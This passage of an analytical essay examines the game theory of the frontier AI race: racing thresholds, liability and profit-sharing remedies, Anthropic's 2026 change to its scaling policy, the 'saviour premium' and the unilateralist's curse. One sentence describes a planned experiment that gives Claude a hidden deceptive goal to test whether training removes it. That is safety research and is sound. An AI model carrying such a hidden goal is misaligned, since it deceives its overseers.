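The loss cancels completely only in the first row. At 90% the racing threshold triples to 3.75, and it keeps rising as the catastrophe gets worse, so the loss again deters racing, but only partly. A player that is 90% sure its rival will deploy will still race for a prize of 10 when the loss is 100, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had deployed.

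The last row corresponds to a nuclear standoff, which Tan treats as the opposite of AGI. In a standoff, a side that doesn't strike first survives as long as the other side doesn't strike either, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to wait. The competition between frontier developers probably falls somewhere in between. Where it falls matters most for extinction, because a little doubt about the rival makes more difference when the loss is larger.

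*The Selfish Moratorium* argues that if losing control of a superintelligent system would be bad enough, even a purely self-interested state would do best by joining a moratorium. That is right if the moratorium also stops the state's rival. If the rival would continue regardless, a state that stopped would face almost the same risk and lose the chance to benefit from building the system first.

The chance that a rival deploys also depends on what the rival expects. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 100, a player should deploy first if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to deploy anyway, and should wait if it thinks the chance is lower. Both can therefore wait if each expects the other to, but both will race if each expects the other to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly objects to the idea that racing is always best, because one side's racing makes the other more likely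 to race. Tan cites a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas he models a race in progress. But companies in a race still make new decisions every few months, and each decision can change what their rivals expect.

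Even a rival that is certain to deploy may do so later, after more safety research. Tan uses an equation for players whose systems differ in safety to show that an actor who thinks its rivals are less safe has an extra reason to be first (the saviour premium). The same equation implies that waiting protects a player if the delay makes the rival's system safer. If waiting means that the rival deploys a system with a 90% chance of being safe instead of 80%, the racing threshold in the example rises from 1.25 to 13.75.

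Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of extinction, wouldn't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction also depends on the first row of the table. If an accident convinced both players that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 rather than 100, and each thought the other was 90% likely to go ahead, racing would start at 26.25 instead of 3.75.

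Commercial competition may also be less dangerous than Tan's race because companies can often withdraw a product. In the two-company model of Choi and colleagues, a company can take an unsafe system off the market after one period, and it pays for part of the harm. Competition then pushes both companies to release too early when the danger is moderate and being first brings a large advantage. As the danger grows, they may instead wait too long, each hoping the other will release first and reveal whether such systems are safe. If the danger is greater still, neither releases early. These results are reassuring for accidents a company can stop, but no company could withdraw a system that had already escaped its control.

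### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, when rivals are hostile enough, the risk of catastrophe rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is may keep some safety precautions, but it will cut whatever it can if it learns that the rival is just behind.

Emery and colleagues, in a preliminary draft, trace this result to the assumption that the team with the higher performance always wins, however small its lead. They let luck play a part, so a small lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. Teams then cut corners when they learn they are close together and relax when they learn they are far apart. The more luck matters, the more the tendency to relax dominates, and public information is often safer than secrecy.

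In the 2016 model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can too, the race generally becomes riskier, partly because teams that fall behind tend to cut more corners and partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

Tan sees similarly mixed effects from verification, meaning checks on computing power and independent safety audits that show each player how far the other has got. A leader that can confirm its rival is years behind has no need to rush. But near the end of the race, a player that sees its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid losing.

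Competition complicates the problem of biased advice. A developer that publicly tells a government exactly what its unreleased systems can do may also be informing its competitors. Rivals could hurry if they learn that a system is very capable, or try to overtake the developer if they learn that the system needs another year of testing. A company could therefore share the public's view on how much restraint is right and still have a competitive reason to be vague. Confidential reports to a regulator would reduce this problem, but they leave the public dependent on the regulator.

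### The number of competitors

The models so far have mostly had two players, but at least five companies build frontier systems. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of companies changes the race. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

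They also find a critical market size above which achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a company to an expected loss, yet the companies still race. Tan's loss of 100 can illustrate this, with a prize of 50 and no deployment cost. If the winner's system has an 80% chance of being safe, winning is worth 40 − 20 = 20. If more competitors push that chance down to 60%, winning is worth 30 − 40 = −10. But losing is then worth −40, so every company still wants to win. In this example, the critical size is the number of companies at which the chance of safety drops below two-thirds.

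Dziuda explained the reasoning in a June article from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school. A catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it was in the market, she said, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This helps explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn the public about AGI while building it. It doesn't show that any particular company is building for this reason, since a company that thinks the danger is small would also build.

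The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because a company that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Taxing or rationing computing power could therefore increase the danger if there are few companies and reduce it if there are many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers, or a cautious public project competing with private companies, can sometimes improve matters.

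*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, suggests the opposite about the number of competitors. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends on whoever chooses the loosest restrictions. Being stricter than the loosest player only lowers a player's chance of winning, so in any stable outcome without random choices, all players are equally loose. How loose depends on the player who values winning most. Dropping all restrictions is always one stable outcome, because no player can make the world safer by being careful alone.

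In that model, two competitors are usually the worst case. In its simplest version, a player who loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.09 points against nine. When there are many competitors, a small advantage seldom decides the winner, so each player has less reason to take risks for it.

The two papers differ because they describe different kinds of competition. In the 2025 paper, the only drawback of restrictions is lost competitive strength, while in the 2026 paper, more companies have to share a fixed pool of resources. Both imply that one developer would be safer than two. They disagree about whether five would be safer than two, which is closer to the choice competition authorities face. Merging a few frontier developers could reduce the danger by the 2026 paper's reasoning, but by the 2025 paper's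 it could increase it unless only one developer remained. A merged company would also have more power over its customers and over governments.

Polborn's paper strengthens the case that competition matters even for people who greatly fear catastrophe. If a small technical advantage is almost certain to decide the winner, players drop all restrictions even when the prize is trivial compared with what they could lose. Tan reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. Both results rely on a contest in which small leads matter a great deal.

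### Making the leader pay, or the follower gain

One of the two ways Tan proposes to close the suicide region is liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system. The shared loss cancels out because both players bear it, but a private penalty remains in the leader's payoff. In the example, a penalty of 50 raises the racing threshold from 1.25 to 13.75. Raising it to 51.25, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together, would take a penalty of 200, twice the loss each player suffers.

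A company can't pay that after a catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to put up the money in advance, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his equations, however, the developer loses the money only if the system proves unsafe. A guaranteed loss of 40 would have the same effect as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the proposal is cheaper than his figures suggest. Covering extinction would still be far too expensive, and he concedes that no company or state could post collateral on that scale. He expects partial liability to help with smaller disasters, but even then, a player who expects to dominate the world might be willing to lose the collateral.

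The other remedy is to make second place more attractive. If the follower received half the prize, nobody would gain by leading, and the racing threshold would become infinite. In the example, though, a 40% share raises the threshold only to 6.25, and raising it to 51.25 takes about 48.8%. Runners-up in commercial AI already do well, as Anthropic and OpenAI show, so Tan's assumption that second place is worthless is doubtful for companies. But by his equation, a good second place reduces the pressure to race without coming close to removing it.

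Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* identifies two obstacles. Each company has to want to join whether or not the others do, and it has to trust the others to pay if they make such profits. The paper finds that, until a clear leader emerges, companies can often agree on a clause that makes them safer and better off. Once one company is well ahead, it has much less reason to promise to share its profits with the others.

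*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds a go-between to Tan's model to help companies share computing power and data. Because cooperation would speed up progress and so add some danger, the go-between would charge a fee large enough to cover the added risk. Companies that cheated would lose access to later deals. The paper finds that companies would prefer this to negotiating directly or staying apart, but only on the assumption that direct deals are expensive to arrange and verify. The scheme would also have to start before progress became too fast.

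### Why companies in a race may want common rules

Penalties and prize-sharing need someone to enforce them on every competitor. In the models, companies have self-interested reasons to want this enforcement. In Tan's example with a prize of 10, a company gets −13 from leading, −20 from following, and 0 if both companies are banned. Each company would therefore oppose a ban on itself alone but welcome a ban on both.

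Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a model to reach a similar conclusion about slower, safer development. If one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, but common rules solve that problem, so a company may support them out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris. Frontier developers do call for regulation, but the model can't show whether they do so for this reason.

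The agreement breaks down when one company is confident that it will win. Suppose the prize in Tan's example is 30. The winner now expects 24 − 20 − 1 = 3 and the loser −20. A company prefers the race to a common ban only if it thinks its chance of winning exceeds 20/23, or about 87%. The two companies together still expect to lose 17, so the confident company would be blocking a ban that benefits them jointly, and it might be wrong about its chances.

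Competition therefore biases a developer's statements about danger differently in different situations, so the public can't correct for it with one fixed adjustment. A company has reason to understate the danger when a government is considering restricting its product alone, because its rivals will carry on. If the rule would apply to all developers, the same company may have reason to describe the danger frankly, and one that is falling behind may have reason to exaggerate it. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the model was no riskier than its rivals' products, which a company would have said either to protect its position or because it was true.

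## The case that a careful developer should take part

A developer can accept that racing is dangerous and that everyone would be safer if nobody built AGI yet, and still conclude that it ought to compete because someone worse would otherwise win. If this third view of developers' interests is right, the public should want the careful developer to take part, and the developer's wish to win doesn't by itself put it at odds with the public.

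Amodei used this kind of contrast when Anthropic's shares began trading. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI would go with little attention to safety and with an obsession with safety. He said Anthropic had been obsessed with safety from the start.

Tan finds similar reasoning at three companies. He cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Musk launched xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Altman has argued that AGI led by the United States and other democracies is the only hedge against authoritarian versions. Tan interprets all three as claiming to be better at safety, but that fits Amodei best, because Musk's argument is mainly about what an AI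 should value and Altman's is about who should control it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. That promise follows from the argument for taking part, since a company that competes only to keep a less careful developer from winning should be willing to let an equally careful one win.

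### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on up to three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. One is that a rival will build the system anyway. If no rival would, the system won't be built if a careful developer steps back, so it doesn't matter who would have built it more safely.

Another claim is that the rival is less safe. If both companies are equally safe, stepping back changes who gets the prize but not the chance of catastrophe.

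Developers also claim that being at the frontier gives them influence over the rules and norms that other companies follow. That influence could justify taking part even for a company that expected to lose the race, because it might make the winner safer.

Anthropic also argues that safety research needs frontier models. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Vox in 2023 that such research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models". His colleague Evan Hubinger was then planning to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training would remove the deception. A model too weak to deceive anyone would be useless for that experiment. Researchers need access to a powerful model for this work, but they don't necessarily need to build or sell one. Vox also observed that a company's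 claim to need billions of dollars for safety research could look "more than a little self-serving".

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic applied the argument to its own promises in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework for catastrophic risks it had followed since September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's earlier description of the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

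Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason to take part. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research or benefit the public. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME magazine there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

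Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise because of what it expected its rivals to do.

In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) described three practical problems. First, its tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they could not show that it was dangerous either. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and a long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results. The company therefore had a weak case for asking others to slow down. Second, it found that the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could provide on its own some of the safeguards that more capable models might need. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that the highest level of security against theft by states was "currently not possible".

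Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration could have forced a costly pause. In the cheap talk model, a developer that loses less by admitting danger has less reason to understate it. Dropping the promise to pause may therefore make the company's reports more candid, although the public would also have less protection.

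The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. A later version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that the default has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. For future systems, it now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has not lowered the safeguards already in place.

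In an appendix, Anthropic sets out when it would still delay. The commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic had or was about to have such a model, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all its competitors at that level could make such an argument, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026.

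These conditions fit the argument well, because Anthropic promises to hold back when nobody else is about to build the system, or when everyone else who might is also careful, and in both cases nobody worse would build it. But Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. When the evidence is unclear, it remains free to continue. If it justifies continuing largely by the risks that other companies' systems already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, must approve its risk report.

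### What Anthropic told investors about falling behind

Anthropic gave investors a commercial version of the same reasoning. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, interpreted the filing as suggesting that Anthropic is best placed to deal with AI risk. But according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures, leaving dangers that its own approach could not fully address.

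Anthropic acknowledged in its IPO filing that caution might lose it business. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's warning that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so even a short delay could be expensive. Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

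Anthropic has also made it harder for itself to stop. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. It must pay this however its business does. A developer with such commitments can truthfully say that it can't afford to pause alone, but that is partly the result of its own decisions. A company that cared only about profit would also refuse to pause alone, so a developer's refusal is little evidence of its motives.

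### The saviour premium

Tan's model can show how strong the fear of a less careful rival might be as a motive. In his baseline the shared loss cancels out, but it no longer does so if the player thinks its own system is safer. Let π_self be the probability that its own system is safe and π_rival the probability that its rival's is. If second place is worth nothing, the player expects:

Leading: π_self*V* − (1 − π_self)*D* − *I*

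Following: −(1 − π_rival)*D*

The advantage of leading is the difference between the two:

π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

The last term, *D*(π_self − π_rival), is the saviour premium, the extra reason an actor has to be first if it believes its rivals are less safe.

Suppose the player loses 100 in a catastrophe and 1 by deploying, and believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%. The premium is then 100 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 5, which is more than the 1 it loses by deploying. The player would therefore deploy even with no prize, because it expects to lose 20 + 1 = 21 by leading and 25 by following.

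A safety lead of just over one percentage point would be enough for that. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, a lead of just over a tenth of a point would be enough. A worse catastrophe therefore makes such a player more eager to be first. Tan concludes that the people who worry most about catastrophe, and about their rivals' safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race.

The calculation assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. If the player thought the chance was 80%, it would expect to lose 0.8 × 25 = 20 by holding back, less than the 21 it would lose by leading, so it should wait. With these numbers, deploying for no prize makes sense only if the player is more than 84% sure that its rival will deploy.

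A careful developer will also find it hard to deploy first and be safer than its rival. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the rival deploys after twelve months, when its system has a 75% chance of being safe, a developer that learns at the same rate needs almost fourteen months to reach 80%. To reach 80% and still deploy first, the careful developer would have to learn at least 16% faster.

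The case also depends on the developer still being more careful than its rivals when the decisive system arrives, and evidence that it is more careful today would not prove that. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could cloud a listed company's safety decisions, such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic's founders can dissolve its Long-Term Benefit Trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described how founders and employees might side against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Anthropic also acknowledged in its prospectus that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News.

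### Two rivals cannot both be the safer one

Now suppose both players believe they are five points safer than the other. Each puts its saviour premium at 5 and would deploy even for no prize. Those premiums add up to 10, but at most one player can be right. If the first really is five points safer, the second is five points less safe, so their true premiums are 5 and −5, which add up to zero.

The public can learn little from a developer's claim to be safer than its rivals if all the rivals make the same claim. It needs an independent comparison of the developers' safeguards.

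Developers might each be right by their own standards if they mean different things by safety. One may worry most about losing control of an AI system, and another about an authoritarian government controlling it. In that case their disagreement is partly about values, and being more technically skilled would not entitle either developer to settle it for everyone else.

The industry's history suggests that this argument can create more competitors. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried about Google's lead in AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that would put safety first, and launched it in 2021. Musk later launched xAI because he distrusted OpenAI and Google.

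### The unilateralist's curse

Even selfless developers could make this mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate may be wrong. The step therefore goes ahead whenever the most optimistic of them favours it.

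Suppose five developers could each release the same kind of system, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they released it only when at least three of the five agreed, the chance would be under 1%. In practice, developers read the same research and share many assumptions, so their errors overlap and the gap between these two chances would be smaller.

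Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, which they can do by pooling their evidence before acting or by accepting a joint decision they disagree with. Someone who finds that nobody else is willing to act should also treat that as a sign that they may have misjudged the case.

The saviour premium and the curse are different problems, although Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the curse. A developer can have a saviour premium without being wrong about anything, and the curse can affect people who have no rivals. The two do make each other worse, because the developer that most overrates its own safeguards has the largest premium and is therefore the most likely to deploy first.

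A defender of taking part can reply that the curse matters only if everyone might otherwise hold back. If a reckless company will release the system anyway, one more mistaken release changes little. That is true, but each careful developer may be counting the other careful developers among those who will go ahead regardless. If they are all building only because the others are, an agreement could stop them all.

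### When entry makes the race more dangerous

A careful developer can change how its competitors behave by joining the race. Suppose that without it, the winner's system would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer has a 25% chance of winning, and its own system would carry a 20% risk. If nothing else changed, its entry would reduce the overall risk by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 percentage points. But if the extra competition made every developer hurry, adding two points to the risk of each system, the overall risk would be 0.75 points higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

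| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | 25% |
| It enters and nothing else changes | 23.75% |
| It enters and every system becomes two points riskier | 25.75% |
| The same, but its influence makes each rival one point safer | 25% |

To make up for the two points, the newcomer would need a 40% chance of winning with a five-point safety lead, or an eight-point lead with a 25% chance. Otherwise the case for entry depends on influencing rivals to be safer, which can reduce risk even if the newcomer rarely wins. The last row breaks even because rivals win three times out of four, so making each of them one point safer removes 0.75 points.

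The developer's private incentives might favour entry even when the public loses. If the newcomer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, an extra 0.75 percentage points of risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.75. If it has a 25% chance of winning a prize of 10, and a 78% chance that its system is safe, the prize is worth 1.95 to it on average. It therefore gains as long as entering costs less than 1.2, while everyone outside the race is worse off. A founder who overestimates his company's influence by one point could sincerely believe he is entering for the public's benefit.

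A company loses influence if it falls behind, so it can also use the influence argument against every later pause, including one that would do more good than the company's influence would. The argument needs some limit, such as the conditions in Anthropic's appendix or the promise in OpenAI's charter.

### Whether entry raised standards or sped up the race

Anthropic offers some evidence that it has raised standards. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies added filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks, and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also says its policy made it develop better safeguards for its own models.

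This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced what companies write down, but weaker evidence that rivals' systems became safer, which is what the table requires. Governments also deserve some credit, since 16 companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks of this kind.

A company that others imitate can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's 2026 policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new public risk reports. They came to view the policy more favorably as they studied it, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for.

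Some of Anthropic's early supporters seem less persuaded than they were. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's entry sped up the race. Anthropic certainly competes hard. Yeni Safak reports that OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. It also reports that neither company nor Google has held the lead for long. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. One would expect all this if Anthropic had added to the pressure, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

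Defenders reply that the rivals would have emerged anyway. OpenAI and Google were building large models before Anthropic existed, and Chinese developers are now close behind. Yeni Safak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. The Chinese company Moonshot sells access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

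These facts are strong evidence that somebody would have built powerful AI without Anthropic, but weaker evidence about when. The table depends only on the assumption that the newcomer's entry makes its rivals hurry, not that they would otherwise have stayed out. Some of the followers' speed may also come from the leaders, because a developer can train its model on a better model's outputs and copy methods that have already worked. If so, slower progress at the frontier would slow the followers too, and a careful developer that paused would lose less of its lead than the four-month gap suggests.

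### Whether a sincere belief counts as bias

A developer may honestly believe that the public will be safer if it wins. This belief is a bias only if the public would disagree given the same information. Suppose the developer is safer than its rivals, its entry doesn't make the race much more dangerous, and a fully informed public would want it to go ahead. Then the developer and the public want the same restraint, and *b* is zero, however much the developer wants to win.

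If the developer is wrong about its safety lead or its influence, a public with the same evidence would want more restraint than the developer does. This gap is a bias even if the developer has no selfish motive, and it will distort the developer's statements in the same way as those of a company that wants less restraint in order to make money. If the danger is 0.6 and the developer sincerely thinks that restraint of 0.5 would serve the public best, it has a reason to say "low". It may also have fewer scruples about doing so, because it thinks an exact answer would lead the public to hold back the safest company.

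Taking away the developer's profits would not correct an honest mistake, but an independent comparison of its safeguards with its rivals' might. Honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart from self-interest, though, because a founder with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to find the argument for taking part convincing.

A developer with this belief also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' systems and understate the danger of its own. The public should therefore be wary of its warnings about others as well as its reassurances about itself. If the developer proposes a rule that only its rivals would find hard to meet, it may be exaggerating their danger and understating its own.

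Unlike an ordinary desire for profit, the saviour premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, which makes cheap talk less useful. Suppose a developer always wants 20% less restraint than the public does, so it wants 0.4 when the danger is 0.5 and 0.72 when it is 0.9. Its average bias is 0.1. It says "high" only when the danger is above 0.83, and its messages remove 42% of the public's expected loss, compared with 63% if its bias were a constant 0.1.

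## How much risk developers and the public will accept

Arguments about AI risk often confuse three quantities: how likely a person thinks a catastrophe is, the probability above which they would rather hold back (their acceptable-risk threshold, *p*\*), and how much money or time they would give up to make a catastrophe less likely.

A patient may think an operation has a 3% chance of killing her, be willing to accept a risk of up to 20% because going untreated would be worse, and still pay $10,000 for a better surgeon who could reduce the risk from 3% to 2%. Someone who knew only her 3% estimate couldn't work out how much risk she would accept or how much she would pay to reduce it.

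When the choice is between proceeding and holding back, the bias is the difference between the highest risk developers would accept and the highest risk the public would accept. There is little direct evidence of either threshold, because executives have mostly talked about how likely a catastrophe is, and pollsters have mostly asked about worry, the speed of development and regulation.

### What executives say about the odds

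In October 2023, Amodei gave an unusually specific estimate, putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper also quotes Altman, who in 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It quotes Musk as well, who called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" in 2017, six years before he launched xAI. Neither of these older statements includes a number.

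Amodei's figure covers any civilisation-scale disaster, so he could think extinction much less likely without contradicting himself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human control or some wider existential catastrophe, depending on who is estimating it. The Anthropic employee who put the odds of extinction above 10% in September 2026 was therefore making a stronger claim than Amodei, the company's chief executive, had made.

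AI researchers outside the companies give lower figures on the whole. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The low end of Amodei's range is twice the median, although his range covers more kinds of disaster.

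An estimate is also hard to use without a stated period and an assumption about precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents their estimates of catastrophic risk for 2025 to 2030, assuming "pragmatic mitigations". Amodei's remark specifies neither a period nor precautions, so it is unclear whether the 10–25% is his estimate with or without Anthropic's safeguards.

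### What continuing to build reveals

Unless Amodei thinks that stopping would remove the danger, his decision to keep building frontier models doesn't show that he would accept a 10% risk.

Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if his company continues. Continuing brings him *G* if all goes well, stopping brings him nothing, and a catastrophe costs him *L* whoever causes it. If stopping would lower the chance to *r*, he prefers to continue when

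0.8*G* > (0.2 − *r*)*L*.

If he does continue, an outsider who knew *r* could work out the lowest threshold he might have.

| Chance of catastrophe if his company stops | Lowest threshold consistent with continuing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 19% | 1.2% |
| 20% or more | no lower limit |

So someone who would refuse any risk above 2% if refusing made him safe would still continue if he thought stopping would only reduce the risk from 20% to 19%. In the last row, even someone with a very low risk threshold would continue. Musk seems to fit that row, since Scher and colleagues report that he takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him. An executive who thinks his company makes the outcome safer also fits it.

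Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. One American company pausing alone would gain less time, because its American rivals are closer.

An executive who keeps building can't claim just any threshold. If he said that his company's pause would remove most of a 20% risk of catastrophe, he couldn't also say that he would never accept more than 1%. A better way to find his threshold would be to ask at what probability he would vote to stop every developer, including his own company, although he could still answer falsely without consequence.

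### Who joins a frontier developer

People choose whether to work at frontier AI companies, and that choice can make the staff differ from the public even if money doesn't distort anyone's judgement.

Suppose 1,000 engineers consider joining a frontier AI company. Half think the chance of catastrophe is 2% and half think it is 10%. In each group, half would join only if they thought the chance was below 5%, and the other half would join if they thought it was below 20%. The 500 who believe 2% all join, as do the 250 who believe 10% and have the higher threshold. Those who join have an average estimate of 4.7%, compared with 6% for all 1,000, and an average threshold of 15%, compared with 12.5%. The company's staff are therefore more optimistic and more tolerant of risk, on average, than the engineers who considered joining, and all the staff who believe the chance is 10% have the higher threshold.

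Resignations can have the same effect. When a worried researcher leaves, as one did at Anthropic in September 2026, the average threshold of those who remain may rise.

But some people join AI companies because they think the danger is great and believe they can reduce it. A company that recruits them may have staff who are more pessimistic about AI than other engineers are, but also more confident in their own ability to reduce the danger. Amodei's estimate fits this pattern better than it fits simple optimism.

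The survey evidence is thin. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The gap between industry and academia could be due to chance, because only about a sixth of the respondents worked in industry. Those who did were not necessarily at frontier developers. The gap with safety researchers is much larger, but they too may have chosen their careers because of their views on risk, and most of those surveyed had come through a single fellowship programme.

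Industry staff were also the least likely of the three groups to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. People can support work to prevent a catastrophe even if they doubt that one is coming.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that career choice may lower AI researchers' estimates of the risk, while their understanding of the technical difficulties may raise them. Neither this paper nor Field measured willingness to take risks, the trait that matters for thresholds, so selection for risk tolerance is plausible but unproven on this evidence. It may be stronger among founders, who gave up safer careers, but people willing to risk a career or a fortune aren't necessarily willing to risk everyone's lives.

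### What the public says it would accept

Few surveys ask people for the highest risk they would accept from AI. The closest is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence 2025, an Australian survey of 933 people. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that half the respondents would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

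If those answers are reliable, the median Australian would accept a risk of about 1% at most, even for very large benefits. The same person would presumably accept much less risk for a slightly better chatbot. The result provides little information about the other half, who might accept up to 2% or up to 30%.

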